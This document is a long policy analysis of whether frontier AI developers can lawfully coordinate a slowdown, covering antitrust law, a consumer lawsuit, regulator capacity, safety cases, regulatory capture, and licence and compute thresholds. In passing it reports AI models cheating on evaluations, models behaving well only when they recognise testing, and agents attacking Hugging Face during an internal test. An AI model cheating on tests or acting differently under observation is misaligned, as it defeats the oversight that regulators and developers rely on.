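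Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second raises the antitrust problem, and Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". He wanted a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain safety conversations (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Governments would have to permit these conversations but not take part in them.

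Altman quickly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, but doesn't quote him. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

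### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts ask whether the restraint is unreasonable. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two ways courts decide this. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal automatically ("per se"), whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

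A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell something. The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers then pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards are in place. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

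| Version | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | High, and possibly illegal automatically |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops another firm's work |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

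The voluntary pause with the least antitrust risk is also the easiest for a developer to abandon. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove an agreement.

The same problem affects OpenAI's charter, which promises that if a safety-conscious project gets close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the help. Felstead thinks carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement to limit output.

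Courts do sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output. The Supreme Court did so for restrictions on televised college football in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, though it still found the restrictions illegal. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since they already sell competing models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

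Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between separate companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI merged, the combined company could halt all its research without violating section 1, while an agreement between the two companies to do the same might be illegal. The merger would have to satisfy section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Antitrust law could therefore make a merger that passes this test look like a legally safer way to slow down than an agreement, even though a merger is much harder to undo.

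### Joint research and safety standards

Much of what developers might want to do together carries less antitrust risk than a pause. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, which didn't require either company to hold back a product. Sharing test methods or accident reports doesn't obviously limit output either, although competitors have to be careful about exchanging commercially sensitive information. But an agreement not to undercut each other's prices would be price fixing, even if its purpose was to let every developer afford safety research.

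The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research some extra protection. Courts have to judge it under the rule of reason, and companies that have notified the authorities about a project pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose a lawsuit over it. A joint project to test models for dangerous capabilities could qualify, but a promise to slow down probably wouldn't, because the Act excludes most agreements that restrict what the partners research outside the project.

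Congress extended the Act to standards organisations in 2004. Felstead says a shared auditor might count as one. That would help the auditor more than the developers, because the extension protects the organisation that writes a standard but not the companies that help write it.

That limit is justified because frontier developers could misuse an AI safety standard to shut out competitors, for instance by voting for tests that only their own kind of model can pass. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) involved a similar misuse by makers of steel conduit, the pipe that holds electrical wires. To keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code, they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and they won the vote by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of the steel companies stand.

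### Why safety may not be a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a developer might not be able to defend a pause by showing that it prevents a catastrophe. The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

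The Court didn't have to decide whether price competition made buildings less safe, because Congress had already chosen competition and the rule of reason only lets judges consider how an agreement affects it. If an agreement delayed every new model by six months and lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, a court following this precedent would count the delay as a harm and might give the lower risk no weight.

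Developers could reply that their agreement helps competition. They could argue, for example, that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves and that a common standard lets them compare products with more confidence. The 1978 ruling allows this kind of argument, but the argument supports a shared safety standard much better than it supports an agreement to slow development.

They could also argue that AI is different because nobody can avoid a loss of control by buying from a safer developer, whereas a client who worried about careless engineering could pay more for a better engineer. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because most of the people at risk aren't party to any transaction. But a company would be relying on a court to accept a new argument after years of litigation, and would face triple damages if it didn't.

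A friendly administration couldn't remove this risk by itself. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue under the same law. In 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they have since opened a public inquiry into replacing it. New guidance could make company lawyers less wary of safety talks, but only Congress could grant a waiver that protects developers from every potential plaintiff.

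### The lawsuit against four developers

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they are suing on behalf of a class of customers and want triple damages, an order to stop the alleged conduct and a jury trial. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

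In their complaint, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work as confirmation. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and the plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

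This would discourage other companies from asking for permission, but the case has weaknesses. A company can agree with Amodei that the industry should slow down without agreeing with Anthropic to do it. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. American law also generally protects companies that lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. Lehane's remark is probably the most useful evidence for the plaintiffs, but it matters whether the companies were discussing test methods or release dates.

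The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something. Anthropic and OpenAI both released better models in November, so any slowdown is hard to see from outside. Estimating how much better a subscriber's chatbot would have been without a slowdown is even harder.

### Carmakers that agreed to be less clean

Antitrust authorities have good reason to be suspicious when a few large firms want to discuss safety. In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and to install them only on dates they all accepted. The carmakers had also agreed in the 1950s to share patents on the controls without charging royalties, which seems a sensible way to spread a useful technology.

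In one of the alleged agreements, made in 1964, the companies decided to tell California's regulator that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, although the government said they could have done it a year earlier. California then approved four devices made by outside companies, which triggered a requirement for exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers met it with their own technology. They settled the federal case later in 1969 without a trial or an admission of guilt, and accepted a ban on such agreements.

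The European case is better established, because the companies admitted their part in it. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about cleaning diesel exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. They could legally develop the technology together, but they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, which assured each that the others wouldn't clean exhaust better than the law required. In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel.

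Both cases weaken the claim that having few developers is safer because they can agree more easily. According to the authorities, the four carmakers in one case and the three groups in the other agreed not to compete on making cars cleaner. In California, it took outside suppliers to show that the big companies could move faster. If a few AI developers told a regulator that some safeguard was impossible, a smaller rival that had built it could likewise show that it was possible.

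The carmakers held back safety technology, while Amodei wants developers to hold back dangerous capabilities, so the cases don't show that every agreement between competitors harms the public. But developers who agree to limit dangerous capabilities could also agree to limit their safety work. If three developers agree to spend at least 10% of their compute on safety, each can still spend 20% to attract customers or staff who are worried about it. If they instead agree to spend exactly 10%, none of them has to worry that a rival will spend more, and safety could end up worse than without an agreement.

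### What a waiver should allow

A waiver for safety talks should therefore cover minimum standards, not maximum ones. It should probably also exclude prices, customers and the dates when companies introduce new safeguards. The European Commission made a similar distinction for the carmakers when it told them that some of their cooperation was acceptable, such as standardising the filler neck of the AdBlue tank.

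Someone would also have to check what the companies discussed. Daimler's confession exposed the diesel cartel years after the meetings began, which would be far too late in AI, so Amodei seems too trusting when he suggests that governments need only permit the talks. The Defense Production Act offers a stricter model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored for national defence. Its rules put officials in charge of the meetings and let the competition authorities monitor them.

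Limits on speed are harder to fit into a narrow waiver than talks about safety methods. They would need a trigger, a way to end them and a maximum duration. Otherwise, a temporary slowdown could become a permanent truce between the leading companies. Felstead favours legal protection for safety cooperation but opposes a general exemption for AI developers.

An American waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements but exempts some whose benefits outweigh the harm. Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission to approve an agreement in advance. Now, as Constantin notes, they have to judge for themselves whether it qualifies for the exemption, and the only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability standards.

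Hua and Belfield examined this problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), years before any developer asked for a waiver. They found tensions between competition law and forms of cooperation that AI researchers had proposed, but thought developers could reduce many of these tensions by designing the cooperation carefully. This is more reassuring for shared tests and research than for a joint pause, whose purpose is to hold back development.

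### Is pacing a way to keep rivals out?

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competitors. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the narrow permission to talk that Amodei had described. Hanley and Rao also reject the exemption, but they still want safety talks to happen under a different structure.

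Anthropic answers the charge by saying that pacing would apply only to the most capable models and leave everyone else free to catch up. This is a fairly good reply, since challengers that maintain their pace would gain on leaders that slow down. A rule that required every developer to run the same costly tests would do much more to protect the leaders from competition.

But pacing would still save the leaders money on the next generation of models and give them less to fear from each other. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That's a reasonable thing to promise companies whose cooperation he needs, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that pacing would hurt their business. And if the limits also applied to any challenger that caught up, it could match the leaders but never overtake them.

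Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry design its own oversight. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The critique is especially persuasive about evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have to admit those supervisors and face large fines if they break the rules, whereas a company can ask an evaluator it has invited to leave. Evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them may also hope for a job at the company they are judging.

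David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, agrees with Karpf that Anthropic shouldn't set the pace for everyone, but he doesn't want the government, which Karpf would prefer, or anyone else to set it. In August, before the essay, Sacks said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", likening it to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would handicap the United States against China, as Fortune (2026) reported.

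### The White House accord

On 29 September, the administration chose something closer to self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions possible future laws or regulations but sets no penalties. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

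The accord avoids most of the antitrust problem because it doesn't limit what anyone develops or sells, but that also makes it a weak way to slow down. Gan predicts that it won't slow the race, because each developer can still choose how much of its compute goes to capability research. Audits could make that research safer, but getting ahead would improve a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize as much as before.

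By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators had begun working with Anthropic and proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. A law that set the pace would solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. It would work with nine developers as well as with three, provided the government could tell whether they were obeying it. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

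## Whether regulators watch a few developers better

A law that slows AI development works only if somebody can check whether developers are obeying it. Few people can, because inspectors need to understand how developers train frontier models and how to find dangerous abilities that ordinary tests miss, and most people with these skills already work for the developers. Inspectors also need deep access, because they can learn little from the public version of a model about what its developer runs internally or how easily someone could steal the model. If the number of qualified inspectors is fixed, they can give each developer more attention when there are fewer developers.

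### Sixty evaluators

A regulator with 60 evaluators could assign 20 to each of three developers, but only five to each of 12. This comparison overstates the advantage of having three, because only part of the work grows with the number of developers.

Evaluators have to learn each developer's internal tools, agree on terms of access, examine its security and follow its research plans. A merger between developers reduces that work, but it saves little of the work that grows with the number of models or with their deployment. Google's models differed so much in Gray Swan's cheating tests that an evaluator could not have tested one and assumed the others were similar. When a company connects a model to new tools or to a power grid, someone may need to check that the safeguards still work, and heavier use brings more accidents to investigate.

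In the table, keeping up with each developer takes four evaluators, and the rest test models.

| Developers | Models a year | Evaluators assigned to developers | Evaluators left for models | Evaluators per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 48 | 12 | 48 | 1 |

Going from 12 developers to three lets a regulator with fixed resources spend four times as much effort on each model, but only if each developer releases as many models as before. If the three remaining companies release 48 models between them, as the 12 did, the gain disappears.

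A regulator overseeing 12 developers could also test only the four most capable models, with three evaluators on each, although it might then miss a weaker model with poor safeguards. Or it could charge each developer for its inspection so that the regulator's budget grew with the industry, but this would not solve a shortage of qualified people.

### Staff, money and powers in late 2026

Britain probably has the strongest team. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to computing power. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release.

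Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days. Having few developers didn't help the institute here and may have hurt it, since the White House needed only a handful of American companies to cooperate.

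The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The companies share details of their models with it voluntarily. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to advance a bill that would put the center into law and authorise its funding.

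The European Union's AI Office has legal powers the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

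Few people are available to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40 in the AI safety unit by late September, while Forkast puts the whole office at roughly 165. More staff would not close a gap in the law, which generally exempts tests that a developer runs before releasing a model. It was therefore unclear whether the office could act over the attack on Hugging Face.

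The EU AI Office's current team of forty has between four and five people for each of the nine frontier developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, which would be almost 18 per developer. The current team could match this ratio only if there were about two developers. Hiring 120 more people would be much less drastic than removing seven companies, but it could be slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes the office's difficulty recruiting, and Lawfare says that qualified independent evaluators are even scarcer.

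Britain has the staff to oversee frontier developers but lacks the powers. The EU has the powers but too few staff, and the United States has little of either. Having fewer developers would ease the EU's staff shortage somewhat but do almost nothing to fix the gaps in Britain and the United States.

### Making developers prove that a system is safe

A regulator can save effort by making developers show that their systems are safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore platforms to submit safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The regulator looks for flaws in the argument and can reject it. If nobody can tell whether the system is safe, the operator can't go ahead, whereas under ordinary rules the regulator usually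 has to show that something is wrong.

An AI developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause one, or that the model wouldn't try. The last argument is the hardest to support, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic has promised that if it has a clear lead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic decides whether the argument is good enough.

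Regulation based on safety cases probably works better when there are few developers. An inspector can apply a standard checklist to hundreds of companies, but each safety case is different. The regulator needs reviewers who can find the weak step in an argument that a company's best researchers spent months preparing. If it has too few such reviewers, it will probably approve cases without really understanding them, and a developer can then point to the approval when something goes wrong.

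The number of models and updates that need review matters more than the number of developers. If a thorough review takes six evaluators two months, 60 evaluators can complete 60 reviews a year. That allows 20 reviews for each of three developers, or five for each of 12. Five reviews a year might cover a developer's main models, but not every update to an agent that it updates monthly.

### The same small group can lobby

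The economist George Stigler gave the standard explanation of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule can be worth a lot to each firm while costing each member of the public very little, so the firms do most of the lobbying.

Mancur Olson's argument about small groups applies here too. Suppose, using the figures from the earlier example, that a $30 million lobbying campaign would win a weaker safety rule that saves the whole industry $100 million. One of three equal developers would still pay for the campaign alone, while one of six wouldn't. If the weaker rule costs the public $500 million, each of 250 million people loses $2 and has little reason to fight it. So the conditions that help a few developers agree to be careful also help them agree to resist oversight.

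Vipra and Korinek list growing regulatory capture among the possible effects of concentration, but the total size of the industry could matter just as much. A firm with a share $s$ of the industry will pay for a campaign by itself if

$$sB > C,$$

where $B$ is what the rule is worth to the whole industry and $C$ is the cost of the campaign. With $B$ at $100 million and $C$ at $30 million, the firm needs a share above 30%. If the industry grows tenfold and the rule becomes worth $1 billion, a share above 3% is enough. In an industry growing as fast as AI, keeping the market divided among many developers would therefore do little to stop each of them from lobbying.

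The lobbying figures fit this, though they're far from conclusive. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the US government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Its business grew quickly over that period, but the number of frontier developers didn't collapse. Meta, which was behind OpenAI in AI but had a far bigger business, reported about $24 million in 2024. Some of that went on issues such as social media, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable.

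Concentration probably has more effect on whether anyone lobbies for the other side. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group, launched in 2025, that opposes state AI laws. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. If the two companies merged, they would take one position, and the opposing view would lose a well-funded supporter. Firms that agree may ask for rules that are expensive for newcomers to follow. But developers don't always want a weak regulator. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

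### Borrowed staff and borrowed tools

A regulator can also serve an industry's interests without being lobbied, because it depends on the companies for information. Most of what it knows about an unreleased model comes from the model's developer. If it's short of staff, it may let the company carry out some of the checks, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

Many of the AI Security Institute's experts also come from the companies. Jade Leung, whom the British government appointed vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This experience is valuable, and it would be hard to find anyone who understands frontier training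 but hasn't worked for a developer. It becomes a problem if officials go easy on former colleagues.

People also move from government to AI developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether commercially valuable information could reach Anthropic but didn't allege that any had.

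These appointments don't prove regulatory capture, but having few developers makes such conflicts of interest harder to manage. If an evaluator can't inspect a former employer, a regulator with three developers loses that person for a third of its work, compared with a twelfth if it has 12. An official who annoys one possible future employer also loses a larger share of their job prospects when there are three developers than when there are 12.

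Governments depend on the developers for technology as well. HM Treasury says that a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of chemistry risks that the company Scale built to help US government agencies assess AI models. Meta, whose models such a test could cover, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. The test may be good, but the government could more easily be sure of that if it had built the test itself.

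This dependence can make a regulator's threats less believable. If a government uses three developers' models in its hospitals, laboratories and cyber defences, ordering one of them to shut down a model could disrupt a third of those services, and the developer knows this. The same order would be much less disruptive with 12 suppliers and systems that can switch between them. A fine avoids the disruption, but under the EU's 3% limit a company with a turnover of €50 billion would pay at most €1.5 billion, which it might accept to get ahead of a rival.

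### Judging each developer by the others

When there are several developers, a regulator can also check one company's claims against what the others have achieved, a comparison that extra staff can't provide. In the car industry, for example, outside suppliers built exhaust controls sooner than the American carmakers had said was possible.

The economist Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a pricing rule in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). Suppose several water companies each have a monopoly in their own town, and the regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. If it sets each company's price equal to that company's own costs, nobody gains by becoming more efficient. Shleifer's rule sets the price for company $i$ at the average cost $c$ of the others:

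$$p_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} c_j.$$

If one company cuts its costs from 100 to 90 while the other companies' costs average 100, its price stays at 100 and it keeps the 10 it saved. Every company therefore has a reason to cut costs, and the regulator doesn't need to know in advance how low costs could go.

An AI regulator could compare safety results instead of costs. On Gray Swan's cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The first three average 4.3%, so SpaceXAI couldn't plausibly claim that no developer could get cheating below half of all runs. A regulator might believe that claim if SpaceXAI were the only developer. The average is a poor standard for OpenAI, though, because Grok raises the average of OpenAI's three rivals to 21%. It would probably be better for safety to compare each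 model with the best result from a similarly capable model.

Such comparisons need the same tests under the same conditions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Shared software also reduces the work of assessing each extra developer, which weakens the case for having only a few.

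In Shleifer's basic model, two identical firms are enough. Real developers differ, and some of the differences in their results have nothing to do with care. If those differences are independent, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then with $N$ developers the average result of a developer's rivals is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{N-1}$. This error falls from $0.71\sigma$ with three developers to $0.30\sigma$ with 12, but the twelfth developer reduces it by only about $0.01\sigma$ and, in the staffing example, needs as many evaluators as the fourth. So the best number of developers for the regulator is probably more than two and fewer than 12.

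Comparing developers doesn't reveal a fault they all share. All five frontier models in the British institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and a regulator that graded them only against each other could have treated some cheating as normal. Developers can also defeat the method by agreeing not to outdo each other, as the German carmakers did with their AdBlue tanks. Such an agreement is easier to reach among three companies than among 12, so a merger can make the regulator's comparisons less reliable as well as fewer.

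### Insurers as inspectors

A government could also bring in private inspectors by requiring developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Insurers have a reason to prevent accidents they would have to pay for. They can audit a developer, charge more for risky behaviour, pay for safety research or refuse cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, examines when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage.

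Some insurers have enforced safety codes and even lobbied for stricter regulation, but others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. For AI, the paper therefore proposes a law that would lead to a single specialised insurer, covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A monopoly insurer wouldn't have to relax its standards to keep a client. The law would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. The paper doesn't expect such a specialised insurer to appear without government intervention.

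Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which its customers own together. This is one of the better arguments for having few developers, because each would bear a larger share of any loss. If four equal members shared a loss of $20 billion, each would pay $5 billion, so each would have good reason to want strict inspections of the other three. With 12 members, each would pay about $1.7 billion and might leave it to the others to push for inspections. But the developers would own their inspector, and the same four companies that wanted to catch a reckless member might also agree on standards that suited all of them.

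The insurer would still have to hire evaluators from the same small pool as governments do. And if its payout were capped at $20 billion, it would lose the same amount in a $20 billion accident as in a $2 trillion one, so it would have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

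## Licences and compute thresholds as barriers to new developers

A safety rule can reduce the number of developers by denying permission to those that fail a test, or by costing more than a small company can pay. Denying permission removes developers whose systems look dangerous, which can lower the total risk a lot if one is much riskier than the rest. If the rule is expensive to follow, it also removes careful developers that are short of money. The expense wouldn't remove SpaceXAI, despite its poor result in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

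### Licences, duties and exemptions

A licence is permission that a developer must get in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) describes two kinds. With a deployment licence, a company could release a model widely only after showing that the model met safety standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. With a development licence, a company would need permission before training a model, and might have to show that it could protect the model from theft and had assessed the risks of the training run.

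Anderljung and colleagues think deployment licences alone may be inadequate, because thieves can steal a model before its release and developers can use it internally without ever releasing it. A deployment licence wouldn't have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing justified only for the most dangerous AI, and warned that it could be excessive for the systems of 2023.

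Developers that must report on their models or have them tested still decide whether to release them. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, a bill that would require developers to give the federal government access to certain models. Developers could still release a model without approval and wouldn't have to fix problems testers found. Under the White House's Executive Order 14409, giving the government access is voluntary.

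Lawmakers can attach an exemption threshold to a licence or to a duty, so the threshold is a separate choice. It can depend on computing power, revenue, spending or what a model can do.

### A fixed cost of $20 million

Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year in evaluators, audits and lawyers, money that could otherwise go to researchers and chips. That is 20% of a $100 million budget, but only 0.2% of a $10 billion one. In the last column of the table, developers that spend less than $500 million are exempt.

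| Developer's yearly spending | Compliance cost without an exemption | With an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The exemption removes the burden where it was heaviest, but it also gives developers a reason to stay just below the threshold. If the company with $490 million spends another $20 million on chips, it must also spend $20 million on compliance, which doubles the cost of expanding. It might stop growing, move some of its work to a separate company, or sell itself to a larger developer that already complies, which would reduce the number of developers. But a company that doubles its spending every year would reach $1 billion about a year later, when compliance would take only 2% of its budget.

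Lawmakers can reduce the jump in compliance costs at the threshold by adding duties in stages or by sharing the cost. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. If the government paid the full $20 million at the threshold and steadily withdrew the subsidy as a developer's spending rose from $500 million to $1 billion, each extra dollar of spending in that range would add only four cents to the developer's compliance costs.

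### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's and California's thresholds are already in force, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws requires a licence.

| Law | Developers it covers | Developers with the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those with general-purpose models, usually above 10^23 operations | Those with models above 10^25 operations, or that the European Commission designates |
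| California's SB 53 | Those with models above 10^26 operations | Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Those with models above 10^26 operations | Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million |

The European Commission (2025) bases its presumption of systemic risk on compute alone, so a start-up that rented enough chips would also meet the threshold. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company adapting somebody else's model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This helps start-ups that build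 on open-weight models.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to five to eight companies, including the leading developers and Microsoft. Companies that pass the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million must still publish a transparency report about each frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

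California's legislature added a revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. According to a California Assembly analysis, it later responded to the bill's opponents by raising that threshold to its present level and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York made similar changes to its law, which originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

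CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that match existing industry practice have become law. These laws add little to the leading developers' costs, because those companies already do most of what the laws require. A newcomer would have to set up the same procedures from scratch, though they are fairly cheap.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

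Better training methods let developers produce the same ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today and the requirement halves every year. In a year, a developer could produce it with half the compute in California's threshold, and in a little over three years with less than the EU's. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more developers can afford to cross the threshold with models that are no longer especially capable.

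Distillation makes this worse, since it can give a small model abilities similar to a large one's. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra, but California's doesn't explicitly cover them. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while working on a task, so a smaller model that works for longer could match a larger one.

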